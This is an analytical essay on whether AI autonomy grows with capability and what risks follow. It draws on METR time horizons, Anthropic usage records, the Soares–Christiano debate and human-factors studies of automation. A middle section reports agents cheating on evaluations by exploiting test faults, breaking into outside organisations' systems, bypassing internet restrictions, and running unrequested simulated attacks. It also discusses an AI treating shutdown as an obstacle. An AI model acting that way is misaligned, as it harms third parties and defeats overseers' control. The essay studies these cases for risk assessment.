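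The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes how much of a system's intelligence comes from acting. He thinks it is very hard to find a better way to turn computing power into intelligence than training a model to predict a fixed body of data. He compares the resulting model to a forklift. In his account, developers then add a light adapter to make the model useful as a chatbot. For GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, he estimates that the predictor accounted for 99.9 per cent of the computation. He still accepts that people will build agents and find them useful, and he does not argue that humans must always be in the loop.

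Capability can grow a long way while autonomy depends on the adapter if Barak is right, whereas Gwern's argument implies that developers who confine their models to fixed data will fall behind those who let models learn by acting. Recent progress partly favours Gwern. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, so Barak's account may still fit those areas. A model can also learn mathematics from rewards by writing solutions for an automatic checker, without access to anything else, and developers who train a model by trial and error need not give it independence afterwards.

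### Long tasks and "wanting"

Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, connects capability with goal-directedness. Some people had argued that language models did not seem to want anything, so those who had warned about goal-driven AI should change their minds. Soares replied that language models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with careful foreshadowing. He considers the apparent lack of wants and the poor performance on long tasks to be more or less the same fact.

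Soares uses "wanting" to describe only a pattern of behaviour, and makes no claim about what happens inside the AI. An AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. We would not normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Within the game, a chess engine wants checkmate in this sense because it gets there however its opponent plays.

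Long tasks involve surprises, and nobody can write down a response to each of them in advance. If a project has ten stages and each can turn out in 30 ways, a complete plan needs about 600 trillion branches. To succeed without such a plan, a system must notice each setback, find another route and keep pursuing the same goal. If it changed goals after every setback, it would rarely reach its original one.

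Part of this is true by definition, since succeeding at tasks full of obstacles means reaching an outcome despite them. Soares himself calls the point almost tautological. He also makes a more substantial claim, that a system that does well on long tasks must pursue some target, but probably not exactly the one its developers intended. Evolution favoured humans who left many descendants, but people ended up wanting good meals and warm nights, and they invented birth control. If an AI acquired goals in a similar way, it might treat attempts to shut it down as one more obstacle.

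Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that a model can be good at working out which action would achieve X without favouring X. One can test this by asking it how to achieve Y instead. A model that explains how to fill a theatre might explain equally well how to empty it, in which case the goal comes from the user.

Christiano points out that such a model, once connected to tools, could get past many obstacles and so would meet Soares's definition of wanting. But its users could change what it "wants" by changing the prompt. He thinks the usual arguments about AI risk depend on wants that people cannot control or test for, and that Soares's argument seems strong partly because it switches between these two meanings of "want". A defender of Soares replies that a want people can control is still a want, and that whether they can control it is a separate question.

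Soares expects goal-directed behaviour to increase as systems get better at long tasks. Christiano also expects more capable models to be more likely to want things, but he does not think long tasks play a special role. He thinks a model that earns high rewards in many situations may come to pursue reward itself, or something that usually accompanies it.

Another participant in the discussion described a case that could help decide between them. Suppose an AI works on a six-month project, and a person rates each hour of its work by how much it seems to advance the project. This training might produce a system that aims to do work a rater would approve of, regardless of how the project turns out. If such a system reliably finished long projects and readily dropped them when told to, the link between long tasks and troublesome wants would look weaker.

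### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measurements of how well AI agents complete long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to attempt them and times their successful attempts. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time.

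Suppose an agent succeeds at 90 per cent of 15-minute tasks, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 10 per cent of 16-hour tasks. Its time horizon is two hours, regardless of how long the agent itself takes.

The 2025 paper estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year at the first rate and about 17-fold at the second. The estimates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. The new set raised the estimated horizon of GPT-5 by 55 per cent and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent.

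METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can act on its own, as people often assume. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't show how much independence an agent has in use, since a company could still require an engineer to approve every command from a model with a 16-hour horizon. Conversely, an agent might work through 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems for days without anyone checking on it. METR would count this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

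The measure therefore counts as a measure of capability in any test of the tendency. Even as a measure of capability, it covers a narrow range of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people it times are more like new contractors than staff who know a project well. METR (2026) notes that most human tasks lasting months require collaboration, which none of its tasks involve. METR also warned in May 2026 that its tasks could no longer give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

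In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some abilities continue to grow exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

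Results from real work are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents complete the company's research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also depended on the type of task. It was 79 per cent for tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent for those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

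A success rate of 46 per cent implies a time horizon of roughly two to four hours, or slightly less, although METR's tests had reached their 16-hour limit months earlier. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google, that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work and that the gap is growing. He attributes the gap partly to benchmarks favouring tasks that a program can score. He disputes the level and speed of progress but not its direction, and OpenAI's figures also show that the ability to work unaided rose within seven months.

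### How much independence people give agents

Records of actual use are better evidence of how much autonomy systems exercise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and nearly a million actions by agents run by its customers. In Claude Code, the researchers measured turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

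The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest turns got longer. The 99.9th percentile rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent, given it more ambitious tasks or benefited from improvements to the product. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, which a loss of ability is unlikely to explain. Anthropic suggests that the cause may have been a rapid influx of new users and a return from holiday projects to ordinary work.

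Turn length is an imperfect measure of independence. If a new model works twice as fast and users give it twice as much work at a time, turn length stays the same even though the agent does twice as much between human inputs.

Approval settings show directly how much autonomy users permit. By default, Claude Code users must approve every action, but they can turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. However, people who distrust the agent may stop using it before they reach 750 sessions, which could explain some of the difference.

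Claude Code also limited its own independence. It stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. About 35 per cent of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches, and 11 per cent asked for approval. Anthropic trains Claude to ask such questions. A more capable agent could therefore act less autonomously than its users allow if its developers trained it to recognise when it was unsure.

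Between August and December 2025, AI's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is what we would expect if autonomy grows with capability, but the models, the product and the users' experience all changed during those months. Similarly, when the company's customers ran agents, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

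Anthropic warns against comparing the length of Claude Code turns directly with METR's time horizons. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted more than about 42 minutes. But METR's figure is the time a person would need, and METR's tests have no users who might answer questions or interrupt. Anthropic still concludes that people give models less independence than the models could handle.

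Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when to count it as finished. Claude made about 80 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. In a typical session, then, Claude was autonomous mainly in choosing how to reach a goal that the user had set.

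Agents' independence varied with the user even when the models were similar. An agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about 12 per instruction from an expert in the task. Some of this gap arose because novices and experts do different work. When Anthropic compared users doing similar work with the same family of models, each of the four steps up its scale of expertise came with about 9 per cent more actions per instruction. If these increases compound, experts got about 41 per cent more actions per instruction than novices, compared with 140 per cent before adjusting for the type of work and model family.

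Both studies cover only one company's models, and mostly software work. Anthropic also used Claude to classify the sessions, because privacy rules prevented staff from reading them. In checks on the customer data, Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the 87 and 67 per cent figures are probably too high.

### Tests of goal-directedness

Time horizons and usage records do not measure how strongly a model pursues a goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this separately from ability. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards a goal someone has given it. They used small subtasks to estimate what each model could do, then gave it larger tasks that required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan.

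Suppose a model measures a block accurately when measuring is its only task, but takes one careless reading when it has to build the tallest possible tower. A less capable model that measures as well as it can while building would be more goal-directed, even if its tower were shorter.

Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that most were not fully goal-directed. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks but differed from its task performance, and motivational prompts affected it only moderately. These results suggest that capability and goal-directedness are different properties, though they may still rise together. The experimenters supplied the goals, so the tests do not show whether models have goals of their own.

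*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports a closer link between goal-directed behaviour and success. It suggests that persistence, dexterity and adaptability come before reliable performance on long tasks, and it presents simple tests of each. In preliminary results, scores on an adaptability test based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 (where 1 is a perfect linear relationship) with scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems.

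Soares would expect this result, since adapting to setbacks is central to his account of wanting. But Christiano would expect it too, because a model can adapt while pursuing whatever goal its prompt gives it. General ability could also raise both scores. To distinguish between the two accounts, testers would have to change the goal and see whether the model kept pursuing the old one.

### Agents that exceeded their permissions

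A model may also do things its operators have not authorised, and breaking the rules of a test is a mild example. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counted a model as cheating when it exploited faults in the test environment or used strategies the task did not allow. The model's time horizon depended so heavily on how METR treated these attempts that the measurement was hard to interpret. METR believes the rate of cheating reflects both the model's own tendencies and the prompts in the test software. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams before publishing its account.

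More serious cases affected outside organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them.

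The same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

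These incidents show that exercised autonomy can exceed permitted autonomy. They also show why permissions and affordances need separate names. Nobody authorised the agents to enter other organisations' systems, but the way their operators set up the tests made it possible. A correctly isolated agent with the same tendencies would have done less damage. The incidents do not show that the agents had set their own final goals, because an agent that attacks a company to learn how a test is scored may still be trying to do well on the test.

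That motive resembles Christiano's prediction that models will pursue reward or something closely connected with it, and the agents' persistence resembles what Soares describes. The incidents are not enough to tell which account is right. They also don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because many of the agents were taking tests in which they were asked to attack computer systems.

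A controlled comparison provides better evidence about capability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether OpenAI models would carry out a cyberattack that nobody had requested, against targets outside their authorised scope. As The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests were entirely simulated, and Astra ran without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are programs meant to block dangerous requests. The figures therefore don't estimate how often the released product would do this.

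Astra, the newer and more capable model, completed these attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs, 4.6 times as often as Sol, which completed them in 6.3 per cent. These figures combine a model's tendency to attack with its skill. If both models attempted an attack in 40 per cent of runs, Astra would have succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts and Sol in about 16 per cent, so only skill would have increased. If both models succeeded equally often once they tried, the whole difference would come from Astra's greater tendency to try. Astra was more dangerous under the test conditions in either case, but only the second case would support the claim that more capable models stay within their permissions less reliably.

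### Separating ability, training and permissions

An agent that acts more independently than last year's version might be more capable, have had different training, or have more permissions. In commercial products, all three usually change together. A company could separate the effect of permissions by running its old and new models under both the old and new permissions. The table below gives invented results for the average number of actions an agent takes between approvals.

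| | Old permissions | New permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 18 |
| New model | 12 | 20 |

The new permissions account for 8 of the 10 extra actions and the new model for only 2, but the company's customers would see the number double from 10 to 20 and might credit the model. Anthropic's data on turn length hint at something similar, but its users chose their own settings. Randomly assigning settings to new users would give a more reliable answer.

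A newer model probably differs from an older one in training as well as ability. To separate the two, researchers could take copies of one predictor, reward one for finishing long tasks, train another on human ratings of each hour's work, and then compare versions that succeed equally often. Testers could give both copies the same tools and permissions, then change the goal halfway through a task or tell the agent to stop. If both copies kept pursuing the original goal equally often, this would favour Soares's view that success at long tasks is what matters. If only the copy rewarded for finishing tasks did so, training would be the better explanation, as Christiano suggests. Testing larger and smaller models trained the same way would then show whether ability had a separate effect.

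If both models in AISI's comparison had the same tools and targets, permissions can't explain the difference between them, but ability and training both could. Researchers would learn more if they also ran the test on versions of one model from before and after its training on long tasks, and counted attempts separately from successes.

The causes can also influence each other. Users give an agent more permissions because it has succeeded before, and companies train models on long tasks because customers will pay for the results. Greater ability could therefore lead to much more autonomy even if its direct effect were small. The cause still matters to an assessor, because an operator can withdraw a permission within hours, whereas a tendency learned in training is present in every product that uses the model.

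## Whether some autonomy means some risk

Even if every intelligent system had some autonomy, the argument would still need step 2, the claim that any autonomy involves some risk. Step 2 is trivially true if any probability of harm above zero counts as a risk. A chess program that picks its own moves has some operational independence, and its computer has a tiny chance of overheating and starting a fire. But the computer could also overheat while displaying a photograph. On this reading, autonomous systems carry some risk only because everything does, and intelligent systems would carry some risk even without autonomy.

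Step 2 would be more informative if it claimed that the more autonomous of two versions of a system is always riskier, but that claim is false. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) discusses industrial plants in which a failure can develop within seconds, such as a pressurised water nuclear reactor. Bainbridge argues that such a plant needs a reliable automatic response because no operator could work out what was happening in time. If engineers cannot provide one, and the consequences of a failure would be unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the plant. A reactor that shuts itself down is more independent than one that waits for an operator's approval, and in an emergency like this it is also safer.

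More autonomy may still mean more risk in many or most cases, depending on what kind of autonomy a system has, what it can affect, and how well people supervise it.

### The shift in the meaning of "autonomy"

Step 1 is true of systems in use if "autonomy" means deciding details that nobody specified. A chess engine is autonomous in this sense when it chooses a knight move, but that choice is no evidence that the engine would pursue goals against people's wishes, for example by resisting being switched off.

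The table below applies each meaning to both steps.

| Meaning of "autonomy" | Step 1: does any intelligence involve it? | Step 2: does it involve risk? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling details that nobody specified | Yes, while the system is in use | Yes, but possibly very little | Every intelligent system in use carries some risk, however small |
| Pursuing goals against people's wishes | No | Yes, and possibly a great deal | Nothing, because step 1 is false |

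The argument is misleading when someone uses the weak meaning to establish step 1 but then draws a conclusion so serious that only the strong meaning would justify it.

Two papers from 2025 argue against "fully autonomous" AI but define it differently. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, applies the term to systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, by Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, uses a scale with three levels. At level 1 a system achieves objectives that people have set, at level 2 it adapts to changes in its environment, and at level 3 it develops its own objectives. The paper calls a system fully autonomous if it is at level 3 and has no responsible human oversight.

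A coding agent that writes an unplanned program to finish a task, and runs it outside its intended limits, would be fully autonomous by Mitchell's definition. If it were still working towards its user's goal, it would be at level 1 or 2 on the other scale. Adewumi and colleagues nevertheless cite Mitchell's finding that risk rises with autonomy as earlier work that supports their position. The finding is a reason to limit what agents can do, but it isn't evidence about systems that set their own goals.

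Adewumi and colleagues also consider autonomous weapons at level 2 dangerous enough to threaten humanity's existence if nobody responsible oversees them. Such a weapon could do enormous harm while pursuing exactly the objective people gave it, without setting any goals of its own.

### A similar dispute about "intelligence"

Philosophers have found a similar shift in the standard argument that AI threatens humanity's survival. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) reconstructs this argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Its conclusion is that a superintelligent AI could have goals that lead to human extinction.

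Müller and Cannon accept both premises but argue that the conclusion doesn't follow, because "intelligence" means something different in each premise. The premise about losing control concerns general intelligence, the broad ability that people have, but at a much higher level. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal.

They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises concern general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones, so a machine that surpassed people in every field should be able to do the same.

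If both premises concern instrumental intelligence, the claim about losing control is doubtful. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays better than any human, but it cannot consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that being switched off would stop it from winning. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think that broadly would not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

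Häggström (2021), a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing everyone would be bad. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the machine would correctly conclude that killing everyone would not be bad. If it means "causes suffering", the machine could agree that it would be bad and still not care.

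For this reply to fail, there would have to be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and any such agent that did so would have to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Häggström doubts that they all hold, but he gives the possibility some weight, which lowers his estimate of the danger without reducing it to zero. He also points out that an objective morality might not favour human survival. If it required as much pleasure as possible, for instance, a machine might replace people with something that produced more pleasure from the same matter.

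Häggström concludes that the risk is "nonzero", but he warns that this word tends to suggest a very small number. He estimates the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years at roughly 10 per cent. The phrase "some risk" in the three-step argument can mislead in the same way.

If Häggström is right, the standard argument survives because a single meaning of "intelligence" makes both premises plausible. No meaning of "autonomy" works as well for the three-step argument. The weak meaning makes both steps true but supports only a weak conclusion, and the strong meaning makes step 1 false.

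Müller and Cannon think that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly, so they do not conclude that AI is safe.

### Harm from systems that take no action

A system does not need autonomy to be dangerous. If a printed table of drug doses has a misplaced decimal point, a nurse who trusts it may give a patient ten times the correct amount. A chatbot that gave the nurse the same wrong figure would do the same harm. The chatbot has some autonomy, since no one approves each word of its answer, but the patient is in danger because the figure is wrong and the nurse believes it.

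Misuse doesn't require the system to act either. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that it can begin with a system that works as intended. Suppose a swindler asks a chatbot for 1,000 friendly letters, each tailored to one pensioner's family and hobbies. The chatbot sends nothing and has no goal that conflicts with its user's. The harm comes from the swindler's aim and from the ease of producing more letters than the swindler could have written alone.

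Advice can have large effects because many people may follow it. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions about medicines each month and gives dangerous advice in one answer out of 10,000. If half the people who receive this advice follow it, the chatbot would lead 50 people a month to do something dangerous. A pharmacist who made mistakes at the same rate and answered 500 questions a month would give one dangerous answer every 20 months.

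Pharmacists also tend to make different mistakes, whereas thousands of people who ask a chatbot the same question may get the same wrong answer. Sienicki and Sienicki raise this concern about institutions. If many essential organisations depend on the same model, they may fail together and be unable to make up for one another's mistakes.

A system that only gives warnings can also cause people to act on a large scale. Mitchell and colleagues describe a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations and command posts prepared for war, until people compared several warning systems and found the error. Mitchell and colleagues use the case to argue that people should keep control of such systems. It also shows that leaving the final decision to people does not remove the danger,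 because the warning alone had already brought them closer to war.

Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is correct most of the time. Users can also become dependent on systems that converse like a person, or emotionally entangled with them, and the consequences may include self-harm. These risks exist even for a program that only prints a language model's reply.

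A program that only gives advice can be almost as powerful as an agent if people rely on it heavily. If doctors accept every treatment a program recommends, patients receive the same treatments as if the program prescribed them itself. The program formally has little autonomy, since a doctor signs every prescription, but its mistakes still reach patients. An assessor therefore needs to know how often people reject the advice, as well as whether they are allowed to.

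### How risk changes as autonomy grows

When an agent carries out its own decisions, a careful person has no chance to reject a bad one. Mitchell and colleagues examine how this and other changes affect risk across five levels of autonomy. At the first level, a program only displays a model's output. At the second, the model chooses between paths that programmers have written. At the third, it chooses which tool to use and what information to give that tool. At the fourth, it also decides which step to take next and when to stop. At the fifth, it creates and runs new code.

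They collected claims about agents from research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, and identified 14 values that agents might promote or damage. Some risks exist at every level of autonomy because they come from the underlying model. Others grow with autonomy, sometimes along with the benefits. Several values fit more than one of these patterns.

| Pattern | Values | Example |
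|---|---|---|
| Risk at every level, growing with autonomy | Accuracy, consistency, humanlikeness, trust, truthfulness | A model's false belief becomes the basis for an agent's next ten steps |
| Risk growing with autonomy | Flexibility, privacy, safety, security | An agent that can pay from a bank account could also empty it |
| Benefits and risks both growing | Assistiveness, efficiency, relevance | An agent saves hours of work, but its mistakes may take hours to untangle |
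| Risk at every level, with benefits and risks both growing | Equity, sustainability | Running the models emits carbon, but agents might find ways to cut emissions |

Inaccuracy becomes more serious when a program has more autonomy. When a program only displays text, a reader can check a false statement before relying on it. An agent that works through many steps may build on the false statement before anyone sees it. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, its errors are independent, and nothing corrects them. It has about a 90 per cent chance of completing ten steps without an error, and about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100.

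The individual steps may also look harmless. An agent might copy a customer list into a shared folder to analyse it, and later make the folder public so that a colleague can open a chart. A person who reviewed either step alone might approve it, but the two steps together publish the customers' details. Mitchell and colleagues think such combinations are hard to prevent, because nobody can list them all in advance.

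Security changes most sharply at the top of the scale, where an agent can write and run new code. At the first four levels, developers control which code an agent can run, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may get around that block in a way its developers did not foresee. Outsiders could also hijack an agent and use its access to steal information or attack other systems.

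Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risks to people increase as users give up control. They argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, because they find many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit. They think systems that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefits and risks, depending on the task and how people are involved.

Their analysis is a set of reasoned judgements. They did not count accidents at each level or estimate how likely each harm was. An agent at a higher level on their scale can also usually do more things, as well as do them with less supervision. Part of the rise in risk they describe may therefore come from giving agents more tools and access, and a developer could avoid that part without requiring more approvals.

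### The case for more autonomy

The same analysis also gives strong reasons to allow systems some independence. An agent could guide a blind person through a busy staircase, where waiting for someone else to approve each instruction would be dangerous. Robots can defuse bombs, remove poisons and work in factories where people would get hurt. In these cases autonomy reduces one risk while adding another, and the person affected may be much safer overall.

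According to Mitchell and colleagues, supporters of full autonomy go further, arguing that fully autonomous machines could help people understand human intelligence and could compensate for human error and irrationality. Others expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, to help with problems such as hunger and climate change and to bring large economic gains. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system even if somebody builds it.

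Most of the promised benefits depend on what a system can do, and it could deliver many of them while people kept the power to stop it. A machine that designs a better crop can wait for a farmer to decide whether to plant it. The case for autonomy is much stronger where waiting is harmful, as in the staircase and failing reactor examples. But those tasks are narrow, and a machine can do them without being free to write its own code or change its purpose. These examples therefore support autonomy over particular decisions rather than the full autonomy that Mitchell and colleagues oppose.

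### People as supervisors

Having a person supervise a machine can be riskier than either doing the job by hand or leaving it entirely to a machine. A person who does the job every day stays practised and alert, and a sufficiently reliable machine needs no supervisor. But when the machine still makes serious mistakes, safety may depend on a supervisor who has lost the skill and attention needed to correct them.

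Bainbridge explains how automation causes this. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. But manual skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new setting, while a novice keeps overshooting it, and an operator who has spent years watching may have become a novice again. When the operator does have to take over, the process is probably behaving strangely and calls for more skill than usual.

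The supervisor also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge reports that operators who control a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its current state. If the supervisor has to take over suddenly, she has no time for this and must act on very little information.

Watching is itself hard. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can help, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

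Even an attentive supervisor may be unable to judge the machine's decisions. Companies often install a computer because it decides faster than people, considers more factors or applies rules more precisely. A person therefore cannot check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge calls checking the decisions "an impossible task". She suggests that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, it should decide at a speed and by methods they can follow, even if this makes it less efficient.

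People can also perform worse with a machine's help than without it. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which this happened because people still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

Bainbridge proposes letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift or practice on a simulator. She thinks training matters most for the most successful automated systems, because their operators intervene so rarely. A company that automates a job may therefore have to spend some of the savings on keeping its remaining staff capable.

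These difficulties apply to AI agents. A coding agent may change 40 files in the time its supervisor takes to read one, and a programmer who only approves changes may gradually forget how the program works. Anthropic's usage records, described earlier, show how people supervise an agent, but not what share of its mistakes they catch.

### What experiments and cars show

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tested the trade-off that Bainbridge described. A meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that compared two or more degrees of automation in tasks such as air traffic control and monitoring industrial processes. Automation has no natural unit, so the analysts ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and calculated rank correlations with performance. A correlation of 1 means that performance always rose with the degree of automation,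 and −1 means that it always fell.

More automation tended to improve performance while the automation worked (average correlation 0.51), but to worsen it when the automation failed and people had to do the task themselves (average correlation −0.34). People's awareness of what was happening also tended to fall as automation increased (correlation −0.29).

The trade-off was much sharper in experiments where the automation went from supplying or analysing information to choosing an action. The correlations in these experiments were 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed, though their exact size is uncertain because they came from at most six experiments. A plausible explanation for the sharper trade-off is that people who still have to choose an action must keep thinking about the situation. An AI system that presents evidence and leaves the choice to its user might therefore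 preserve the user's judgement better than one that recommends an action for approval.

Each increase in automation tended to improve normal performance but worsen performance after a failure, so the best level depends on how often failures happen and how much damage they do. The results do not identify a safe middle level. Most of the experiments used students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict performance in complex workplaces. They accept that the studies were reasonably selected, but argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from simple ones.

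One everyday example is the partly automated car, which steers and controls its speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found little evidence that such systems prevent crashes. Its president, David Harkey, considers them a convenience, like heated seats, rather than a safety technology (IIHS, 2024).

*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) compared crash rates between BMW and Nissan cars with partial automation and those with only simpler safety systems, such as automatic emergency braking. The BMW system brought no significant additional reduction in crashes. Nissans with partial automation crashed less often on motorways and similar roads, but they also crashed less often on slow roads, where drivers would rarely have used it, so something else about the cars or their owners may explain the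 difference. The study does not clearly show that adding partial automation to the simpler systems makes driving safer or more dangerous.

Drivers' behaviour may be one reason. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a month-long study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Drivers were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do similar things while using Volvo's system than while driving unassisted. Some did so from the start, and others did so more as they got used to the system. Many Tesla drivers quickly learned how often the car would remind them to pay attention. Harkey said that if drivers learn from a car that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do that.

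*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that drivers glanced away from the road much more often in some studies, but that findings on attention and workload were mixed overall. The effect probably depends on the car, the road and how long a driver has used the system.

Design can limit the danger. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, a Lexus system gave visual and audible alerts four seconds after a test driver looked away and took both hands off the wheel, and began to slow the car after 16 seconds. Seven other systems did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds, during which a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour covers more than 400 metres.

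### When a better system lets more errors through

A more accurate AI system can lead to more uncorrected mistakes. Suppose, for example, that a company uses AI to decide 10,000 refund claims a month, and staff review every decision before it takes effect. The system gets 5 per cent of the claims wrong, and the reviewers catch 90 per cent of the errors. They correct 450 of the 500 wrong decisions and miss 50, or 0.5 per cent of all claims.

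The company then buys a better system that gets only 1 per cent of claims wrong, down from 5 per cent. With fewer errors to find, the reviewers grow tired and start to trust the system, and they catch only 30 per cent of its errors. Of the 100 wrong decisions, they correct 30 and miss 70, or 0.7 per cent of all claims. The system makes one-fifth as many errors as before, but 40 per cent more errors reach customers.

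A manager who assumed that the reviewers still caught 90 per cent of errors would expect ten uncaught errors a month instead of the actual 70. The reviewers are still useful, because all 100 errors would reach customers without them. They would need to catch half of the new system's errors to match the company's results with its old system.

Suppose a third system gets 0.2 per cent of claims wrong. Without any review, 20 errors a month would reach customers, fewer than with either of the earlier systems and their reviewers. In this example the risk is highest at intermediate reliability, when the system is reliable enough to make its reviewers careless but still makes too many errors to work without them.

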